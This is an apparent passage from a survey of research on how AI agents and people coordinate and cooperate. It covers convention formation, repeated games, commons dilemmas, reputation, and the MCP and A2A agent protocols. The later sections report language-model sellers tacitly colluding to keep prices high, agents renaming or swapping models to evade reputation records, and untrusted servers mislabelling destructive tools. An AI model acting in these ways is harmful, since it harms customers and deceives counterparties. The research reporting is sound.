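Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent had scored about 21 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so its results with near-copies were a poor guide to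 how it would do with people.

Other-play works only if somebody knows the symmetries beforehand, and shuffling removes only the arbitrary choices that depend on them. One Hanabi agent trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't rule out that code, or one in which any colour hint means "discard your first card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can leave several equally good but incompatible solutions, with no consistent way to choose between them.

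### Zero-shot results in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use other-play as a baseline for newer methods. The best recent results come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote programs to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. Each model had two hours to write its program and could test it only against itself. The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to earlier attempts, and then paired the resulting programs.

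One of the games was Overcooked V2, a harder version of a game in which cooks share a kitchen and fetch ingredients, make soup and deliver it. The table gives the range of average scores across six kitchen layouts.

| Agent | With the partner from its own run | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 to 195 | −81 to 40 |
| Other-play | 121 to 175 | −11 to 62 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 138 to 214 | 137 to 211 |
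| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 to 231 | 130 to 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. In layouts that require partners to settle on a convention while they play, the programs signalled which convention they intended to use, watched whether the partner kept to it, and changed it if necessary.

The models' training data may have included descriptions of the game. Both Claude models tested could name all six layouts, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and no model could redraw one exactly. The programs also did well on two new layouts the researchers designed, so memory of the published layouts probably doesn't explain the results.

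Shared background is harder to rule out. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the models share from training on text may help their programs coordinate. If so, the models are strangers only in a weak sense, like two people who both think of the leftmost lever. The results may not extend to agents with little training in common.

Ability alone also doesn't make a model's programs compatible. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would score highest with a copy of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs whose scores dropped more with unfamiliar partners. The same models' programs did better with unfamiliar partners when the researchers asked for programs that would work well with them.

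#### Playing with people

People who play Hanabi often agree on a set of conventions beforehand. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written guide to one such set, so this part of the experiment wasn't strictly zero-shot, although the partners hadn't trained together. They tested the models with a bot that follows the guide and with bots trained on human games from a collection of more than 147,000.

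| Agent | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method with the human-trained bots | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without the guide | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The guide helped a great deal with the partner that used it but made no clear difference with the others. The network in the last row learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the guide. It combined skill from long practice with conventions that others already knew.

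These partners were still bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that the programs would coordinate well with people in real settings. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second rounds of the original Overcooked with agents that had trained with a variety of imperfect partners. Human–AI pairs generally scored lower than pairs of AIs, which the researchers attribute to differences in people's experience with the game.

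### Conventions in populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether a group of language models could settle on a convention without being told they were in a group. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but not who its partners had been. Each agent saw the list in a new random order every time, so always choosing the first item couldn't produce agreement.

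All four models reached a shared name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 did so by about the 15th round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Agents can also agree quickly simply because they all start with the same habit. In a similar game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models agreed as early as the test could detect. In the five models with full records, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they had no need to build a convention.

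#### A bias that no single agent has

Ashery and colleagues found that some names became the shared convention much more often than others, even when the names were equally good and single agents showed no preference. When copies of Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is indistinguishable from chance. They chose it 48.7% of the time on their second turn and 56.3% on their third.

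The bias came from how the agents reacted to experience. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. When those two rounds came in the reverse order, an agent chose Q next only 45% of the time. As M became slightly more common, agents that used it succeeded more often, which made it more common still. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed any of this.

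#### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population had agreed on one of two names, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with one model (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67% with another. It took more of them to overturn the name that the population tended to favour than the less favoured one. Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the less favoured name without any pressure.

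A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for different models are only roughly comparable, because the population size, memory length and time limit varied. Even so, one persistent agent can apparently change what a whole group does. It has an advantage over the rare newcomer in the earlier hunting example, because it keeps using the same name no matter how often that fails.

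### Whose convention wins in a mixed group

Each of those populations consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label specific to its model, so no two models started with the same label. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels. The instructions didn't mention a reward or ask the agents to agree.

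The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven families. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, so no model clearly dominated.

Minegishi and colleagues think stronger models win because they hold to the majority of what they remember. Other labels enter their memory too, but affect what they say less. The researchers give each model a strength *w* and let *x* be its label's share of what the group says. Over time, that share changes at the rate

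*x*(*wx* − *A*),

where *A* is the sum of *wx*² over all the labels. A label spreads when *wx* is above *A* and shrinks when it is below. For three Gemma models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the group, *A* is about 1.02. In the time it takes to replace an agent's memory, the shares start to change at rates of about +4, +2 and −6 percentage points. A small difference in strength is enough to tilt the outcome, and the lead then grows.

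The researchers estimated these strengths from the same trials they used to check their model, so the good match isn't independent evidence for the explanation. The labels also had no right answer, so the trials don't show whether a strong model still prevails when a weaker one has better information.

### A naming game between people and a computer

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, tested whether a person and a computer could develop shared names for objects when each had access to only some of the objects' features. The objects were ten coloured circles with a notch, drawn from three overlapping categories. People saw grey versions that showed brightness, size and the angle of the notch. The computer received numbers for brightness and colour. Neither could sort the objects reliably alone.

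The partners took turns to propose the name A, B or C for an object, and the other accepted or rejected it. Each pair did this 200 times. People decided for themselves, while the computer followed the *Metropolis–Hastings rule*, which compares how well the new name and the current name fit what the listener has observed. If *c* is the category in which the listener has placed the object, it accepts the new name with probability

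min(1, *P*(*c* | new name) / *P*(*c* | current name)).

Suppose the computer currently calls a circle A, and estimates that 80% of the objects named A fall in this circle's category, but only 20% of those named B. If the person proposes B, the computer accepts with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If it had called the circle B and the person proposed A, it would always accept. In theory, if both sides follow this rule for long enough, the names come to reflect what both have observed, although neither shows the other its view.

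In two control groups, the computer accepted every name or rejected every name. The researchers calculated which names best fit both sides' combined observations, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely each side's final names agreed with those names. They also scored how well the computer's names matched the true categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Computer's rule | People | Computer's agreement | Person's agreement | Computer's match with true categories |
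|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | 26 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Accept everything | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Reject everything | 23 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The computer's agreement was clearly higher under the Metropolis–Hastings rule than when it rejected every name. This is a weak test, because a computer that rejects every name can't learn anything from its partner. The rule did not do significantly better than accepting every name on any measure, though a study with groups this small could have missed a moderate advantage. The differences on the human side weren't significant either.

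People's decisions roughly followed the rule, although nobody had told them about it. According to the fitted line, they accepted about 20% of names when the rule's acceptance probability was 0% and about 85% when it was 100%.

### When words arrive but the meaning doesn't

Language models start with a rich shared vocabulary, so a team of them can fail in ways that a dolphin and a fisher can't. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) distinguished several kinds of failure in teams built from copies of one model. Sometimes the information an agent needed never reached it. In one task, an agent had to tell its partner which table entry to look up, and the Gemma model left this out in 32 of 50 exchanges. In other cases, the information arrived but was hard to use. A Qwen model with a complete table of 1,024 entries answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it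 had more room to reason.

An accurate message can also be useless. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the two match. Both understand the figure but learn nothing from it, whereas they could settle the question by naming the connectors. In a fuller version of this task, teams that exchanged probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while teams that shared the specifications got all 60.

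Sometimes, however, partners receive the right words but interpret them differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same maze with different squares hidden and let them talk freely about a route. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row then column, but its partner read them as column then row. The partners seemed to agree at first because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Both agents were copies of Grok 3, so even identical models can interpret the same words differently.

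Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on a maze and found that most did worse working with a copy of themselves, each seeing half the map, than working alone with both halves. In pairs of different models, the results depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The stronger model typically opened by defining its coordinates, but when it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 improved the results of two weaker models that then finished the maze without it. Pairs of different models also disagreed more than pairs of copies, though about the same kinds of things.

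Agents can also mean different things by the same number. An agent that calls a move 90% likely to be right may be right only 70% of the time. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) returned to the maze task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* and found that agents that exchanged stated probabilities often did no better than agents that just proposed moves. Exchanging probabilities became consistently better once the researchers corrected each one according to how often similar reports had turned out to be right.

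#### People and AI describing the same picture

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of words without shared meaning. Partners took turns describing one of ten abstract figures so that the other could pick it out, and after each turn they saw whether they had succeeded. Each figure came up five times.

| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words per description |
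|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | Fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | Fell from 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end |

People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied more on shapes and angles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons as people do. Its partners' guesses about whether it was human were then no better than chance. The descriptions became as short as those between two people, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still made more mistakes than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suggest that matching people's style was not enough because partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see.

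Copies of GPT-5 share all their training, so their success together doesn't show how GPT-5 would do with another company's model. Results for copies also vary. Jones and colleagues report in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) that pairs of AIs became less accurate over time in a task where one partner gave all the descriptions.

Training can help language models form conventions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that none of the ordinary language models tested learned to shorten their messages over repeated games, but extra training taught them to, although people still did better. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), researchers rewarded models both for being understood and for using few words. Human listeners came to respond faster to these models than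 to one that didn't adapt.

#### Linking models without words

Agents can also pass their internal states directly to each other instead of using language. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), this produced more accurate answers than text did for six pairs of Qwen3 models, on the kinds of task used in training. According to *XBridge* (2026), such links between different models can carry the general context of a message but tend to lose its names and numbers, so the paper's method also sends the original words. The method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* needs a separately trained adapter for each new pair of models, and ten models make 45 pairs.

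## Reciprocity and enforcement among AI agents and people

Two agents that share a convention can still cheat each other, because understanding an offer doesn't remove the incentive to take more than a fair share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The agents that misread each other's maze coordinates were an example of miscoordination, since they shared a goal but failed to reach it. Conflict arises when agents' goals differ and they end up worse off than they could have been. Collusion is successful cooperation at the expense of others, such as customers.

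### People playing with machines

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared 25 algorithms in two-player repeated games. The best, S++, switches between simple strategies, choosing from those that seem able to reach a target payoff. It did well with other programs but didn't reliably cooperate with people. The researchers then built S#, which can also send and respond to 19 stock messages, such as proposals, threats and praise. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because they don't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone.

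In the final experiment, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each other or with S#. They could not see whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither the human pairs nor the pairs of a human and S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. S# rarely abandoned cooperation and usually carried out the plans in its messages. Many people broke off profitable cooperation, nearly always to their own disadvantage, and a sizable share failed to keep their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people who had been loyal and honest would have done almost as well as S#.

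In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talk also helps when the partner is a modern language model. Their 234 participants each played seven games of the prisoner's dilemma and knew whether their partner was GPT-5.2 or a person. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games last five rounds on average. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 37 and the other player got nothing. With these payoffs, reciprocity can hold if the chance of another round is at least 35%.

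| Partner | Free-form chat | People | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person | Before each round | 54 | 69% |

The increase came from the people. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games, whether or not it could chat, and was rarely the first to cheat. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% after a single conversation. The people who couldn't chat with the AI came from a different university from those who could, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

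#### Does it matter that the partner is an AI?

Several earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines, a pattern psychologists call the *machine penalty*. In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty among people who could talk to their partner. If anything, people cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but this difference was no longer clear in the last three games.

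Conversation may therefore remove the penalty, but the experiment can't establish that. No pairs of people played in silence, so we don't know whether the penalty would have appeared in this experiment without conversation. People also had two minutes to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with each other, partly because the AI took time to respond.

People seemed to cooperate differently with GPT-5.2 than with another person. Against another person, the most common strategy was tit for tat, which best fitted the play of 40% of participants. Against GPT-5.2, with the same opportunities to chat, it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%. But GPT-5.2 cheated so rarely that many of these apparent unconditional cooperators may have been reciprocators who never had occasion to retaliate. Any who would cooperate regardless would be easy to exploit if an AI started cheating. People kept nearly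 all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish.

### Language models playing each other

Recent language models mostly cheat when they meet only once and are told to maximise their own points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every combination on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which cheating pays. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated without an added reason to.

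The researchers then added different ways to make cooperation worthwhile. On the scale below, universal cheating scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. The last column shows the results of a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One encounter | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
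| Reputation | New partner each round, with a record of that partner's recent games | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Fuller reputation | The record also covers the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party act for them under published rules | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2, so the earlier condition, *w* ≥ *c*/*b*, requires at least a 50% chance of another round, and the actual chance was 80%. But universal cheating is also stable, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach.

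Contracts raised total earnings, but some models earned much more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Each match-up ran only three times, so the comparison between arrangements is more reliable than the ranking of models.

#### Why reputation did so little

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which the same two agents meet repeatedly, from indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. Indirect reciprocity can work among strangers, but somebody has to keep and share records.

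A simple record of what each agent did can be misleading. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because Bob cheated Carol. The record shows only that Ann refused, so her next partner may treat her as a cheat. A fuller record would also show what Bob had done and so protect people who punish cheats. Theorists therefore expect the fuller record to help, but in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, it did no better than the simple record and may have done worse.

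The models' responses help explain the poor results. When a partner had just cheated, the models cheated 80 to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so there was little reason to build a good record.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that when group members decide together whether to help, every stable cooperative rule has the form "all good, help; one bad, halt". When language models judged who was good, they tended to be too forgiving to prevent exploitation over the long run.

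There is less evidence about partner choice. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites an experiment in which language models forming networks preferred links to models like themselves. This preference rewards cooperation only if similar models are also better partners.

#### Older results and smaller models

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and older models in ten-round games. When a program cheated in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. But it resumed cooperating when the instructions mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

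GPT-4's unforgiving play may not have been a mistake, because the models had been told that the game would last ten rounds. Nobody can punish cheating in the tenth round, so selfish players should cheat then. Since they will cheat in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It fails if players don't know which round will be the last, so Tewolde and colleagues decided at random whether the game would continue.

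Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds with GPT-4. Joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose slightly when GPT-4 had to predict the person's move before choosing its own.

Other language models have been more forgiving. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of those strategies. They avoided being the first to cheat, retaliated when a partner cheated, forgave, and adjusted within a few rounds when a partner changed its strategy.

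Some small language models keep cooperating even when reciprocity gives them no reason to. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told five such models, including Llama 3.1 8B, that their partner would change between rounds. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in a similar game. A high cooperation rate alone therefore isn't evidence that a model reciprocates.

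### Cooperation across generations

The selection column in the *CoopEval* table gives results for a changing mix of models, none of which learned, as might happen if users switched to whichever model earned them the most. Selection strengthened whatever behaviour the rules already rewarded. Without repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the more cooperative models and lowered everybody's score. With any of these added, the models that failed to cooperate earned less and became less common.

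Agents can also pass on strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), each agent starts with 10 units of a resource, and random pairs take turns as donor and recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. At the end, the better-scoring half of the agents survives, and newcomers receive strategies from the previous generation. Giving makes the group richer but lowers the donor's score, so generosity can last only if it brings donations later. This is possible because donors see information about the recipient's reputation. The norms that develop need not all be generous. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as showing that repeated play and selection can produce a variety of social norms.

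### Sharing a lake

Many experiments on shared resources use GovSim, a simulation from 2024 in which a group of language models harvests something that regrows, such as fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the fishing version, in which a lake holds up to 100 fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how many to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

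Suppose five agents each catch 10 fish a round from a lake of 100. The 50 remaining fish double to 100, so after 12 rounds each agent has 120. If one agent catches 20 a round and the others stay at 10, the stock falls to 80 and then 40. In the third round, the agents together try to catch 60 and empty the lake. The greedy agent ends up with at most 60 fish, half of what it would have had by catching 10 a round. It gains from catching more only if the others cut back. If the other four average 7.5 each, the stock returns to 100 every round and the greedy agent collects 240.

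In the original study, only a small fraction of the models tested kept the resource from running out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably bring cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

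All the agents in GovSim have the same right to fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a simulation in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. Holding back then gives the other agents little protection, because that agent may take what they leave for the next round.

Agents can also write their own rules, but they may not adopt them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fish in a lake, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for catching too much, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted those rules down. Such rules could expel members who had not cheated, so rejecting them isn't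 simply a failure to enforce cooperation.

### Paying to punish

Somebody has to enforce a rule against cheating, and doing so can take resources too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each of seven copies of a model 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The agents could keep their tokens or put them in a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't.

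If all seven agents are in the same group, each token in the pool returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything therefore ends up with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed too. Each punishment takes 3 tokens from its target and 1 from the punisher. Six punishments would take 18 tokens from the free-rider, enough to make free-riding unprofitable, and each of the other six agents would need to spend only one token. But each agent would keep that token if another agent punished in its place.

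Most models in this study are now old. Those designed to reason at length often contributed less than the others. Copies of OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, while copies of Llama 3.3, which lacked such training, contributed 18.7. People in an earlier, similar experiment contributed 18.3. These people punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse, so the cooperative models reached high contributions largely without punishment.

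The researchers changed the agents' labels every round, so an agent could punish a free rider immediately but couldn't recognise it later. The experiment therefore tested sanctions with little room for personal reciprocity.

Punishment doesn't improve cooperation if it falls on the wrong agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models could pay to punish others in a similar game, and they punished higher contributors more. The option to punish did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested. Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, because the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next, and the models that punished contributors most already did so in the first round.

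### Partners that can be copied, renamed or replaced

Reciprocity depends on recognising a partner, which is difficult with software agents because an operator can delete one with a bad record and start another under a new name. Researchers call this *whitewashing*. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes such an agent as choosing between keeping a valuable reputation and taking what it can now, then having to build a new identity.

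A small addition to the earlier model shows how much recognition matters. Suppose a partner recognises a returning cheat with probability *r* in each later round, and otherwise helps it as a newcomer. The cheat then expects a total of

*b* + *b*(1 − *r*)*w*/(1 − *w*),

while a reciprocator still expects (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). Reciprocating is at least as good when

*rw* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 90% chance of another round, reciprocity is worthwhile only if partners recognise a cheat at least 37% of the time. If the chance of another round is 50%, they have to recognise a cheat two times in three. If new names are free and nobody can trace them, the chance of recognising a cheat (*r*) is zero, and reciprocity isn't worthwhile however many rounds follow.

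A fee for new names can help. If a cheat pays *k* for a new name before every later round, cheating stops being worthwhile once *k* is at least *c*/*w*. In the first example that threshold is about 1.1, only slightly more than the effort that cheating saves. But honest newcomers have to pay the fee too.

One operator can also run many copies of an agent that look independent, and these could vouch for each other or outvote everyone else. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that copying an agent costs almost nothing and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. It adds that schemes for proving that an account belongs to a unique person rely on things like biometrics, which software lacks.

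An agent can also keep its name when the model behind it changes. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o often cooperated in a single encounter and GPT-5.2 hardly ever did. If an operator moved an agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, its record would be a poor guide to its future behaviour. Anwar and Georgalos avoided this by using one fixed version of GPT-5.2 throughout, but people who deal with a commercial agent usually can't insist on that. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that fraudsters could swap models deliberately to evade reputation systems. It proposes tying an agent's identity to its algorithm, its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a person who is liable for it.

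Memory is the easiest part to supply. *Synergy* (2026) says that without a lasting identity, every partner is a stranger and every relationship ends with the session. The models in these experiments could reciprocate because researchers put the history of play into their instructions. Tewolde and colleagues supplied three rounds, and Lee supplied 20. An operator can do the same, but an agent that remembers past dealings may not respond to them as it did before. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) therefore proposes testing both whether an agent remembers its stated identity and whether it still acts according to that identity after an authorised update.

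Agents can sometimes cooperate without lasting identities. A honeyguide can gain from guiding strangers if enough hunts leave wax, and a contract can make cooperation worthwhile in a single encounter if it is enforceable. In *CoopEval*, the game made the payments automatically, so no agent could vanish without paying.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Sellers face a prisoner's dilemma over prices. They all earn more if all of them keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. *Tacit collusion* means keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. The conditions that help partners trust each other can also help sellers collude in this way.

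Lee tested it with four sellers over 200 periods. Each seller was a cheap language model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with its reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The sellers saw one another's past prices but couldn't communicate, and Lee instructed them only to pursue long-run profit. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times.

The competitive price was 1.33, which gave each seller a profit of 0.08 per period. A monopolist controlling all four products would have charged 2.05 and earned 0.20 on each. If one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, its profit would rise to 0.34. But if the others then returned to the competitive price, it would earn 0.12 less in every later period than under continued collusion, so two periods of retaliation would outweigh the gain.

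In markets with four copies of Claude, the agents earned 79% of the extra profit available from collusion. Agents in Gemini markets earned 72%, and those in DeepSeek markets earned 24%. Agents in GPT markets earned none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices, although the market with one of each model was less collusive than the average of the markets made up of copies of one model. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive, since it opened with the highest price and the others followed. Although Gemini did the most to keep prices high, it was a poor enforcer. Once a market had settled, it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Its rivals profited from this weak enforcement, and Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it.

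#### How far the result carries to real markets

Differences between sellers can matter more than Lee's mixtures suggest. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent mainly pursued immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. With five sellers, it was 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the result. These findings are compatible with Lee's, because Lee varied the companies behind the models but gave every seller the same goal and information. Real sellers are likely to differ in all of these ways.

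The wording of the instructions also affects the prices that AI sellers set. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran 42 markets, each with two GPT-4 sellers, for 300 periods. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested, but less under the set that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. A later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

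Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. When they replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars, so concern about them can't be the whole explanation.

Economists had already argued over similar results with older learning algorithms. Critics said the high prices could have arisen because the algorithms had not tried enough alternatives, and that no firm would wait through such long and expensive training. The second objection doesn't apply to language models, which need no extra training to set prices. The results with language models don't settle whether collusion would survive if demand changed, new competitors entered or managers stepped in.

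The best field evidence Lee cites comes from German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with collusion between the programs, though they were not language models. Such collusion is difficult to address legally because competition law generally requires an agreement, and two programs can keep prices high without one. Lee's results also complicate regulation, since the seller that raises the price may not be the one that profits most.

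## What a protocol for unlike agents can take from the animal cases

Contracts worked well in *CoopEval* because the game itself made the payments. Agents that meet on the internet have no such payment system, but companies have agreed on standards for how agents contact each other and pass on work. Two of these standards cover most of these interactions. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a weather service or a company database. *Agent2Agent* (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another.

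### What the two standards do

An MCP server lists its tools, and an agent's software (the client) calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version released in July, requires each tool to have a name and a *schema*, which sets the form of a request. A tool can also have a schema for its results, which the server must then follow. The specification gives the example of a weather tool that returns the temperature as a number, with a note that the number is in Celsius. A client can automatically check that the temperature is a number, but if the server measures in Fahrenheit and sends 72, the result still passes the check.

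The standard does little to establish who is at the other end. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), clients and servers report their own names, nobody verifies them, and software should not rely on them for security. A separate, optional authorization system can control access. Tools can also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". In a post about these labels, the project behind the standard warns that "an untrusted server can lie" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Such a server could label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files.

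The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that agents can't see each other's memory, tools or plans. An agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its name, skills, address and login requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which may start a *task*. The receiving agent reports the task's state, such as working, completed or rejected, and returns the result as an *artifact*, for example a document or a table.

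Google published A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back it, but *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. MCP is more established, with nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), although downloads don't show how many companies rely on it.

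### One exchange between two companies' agents

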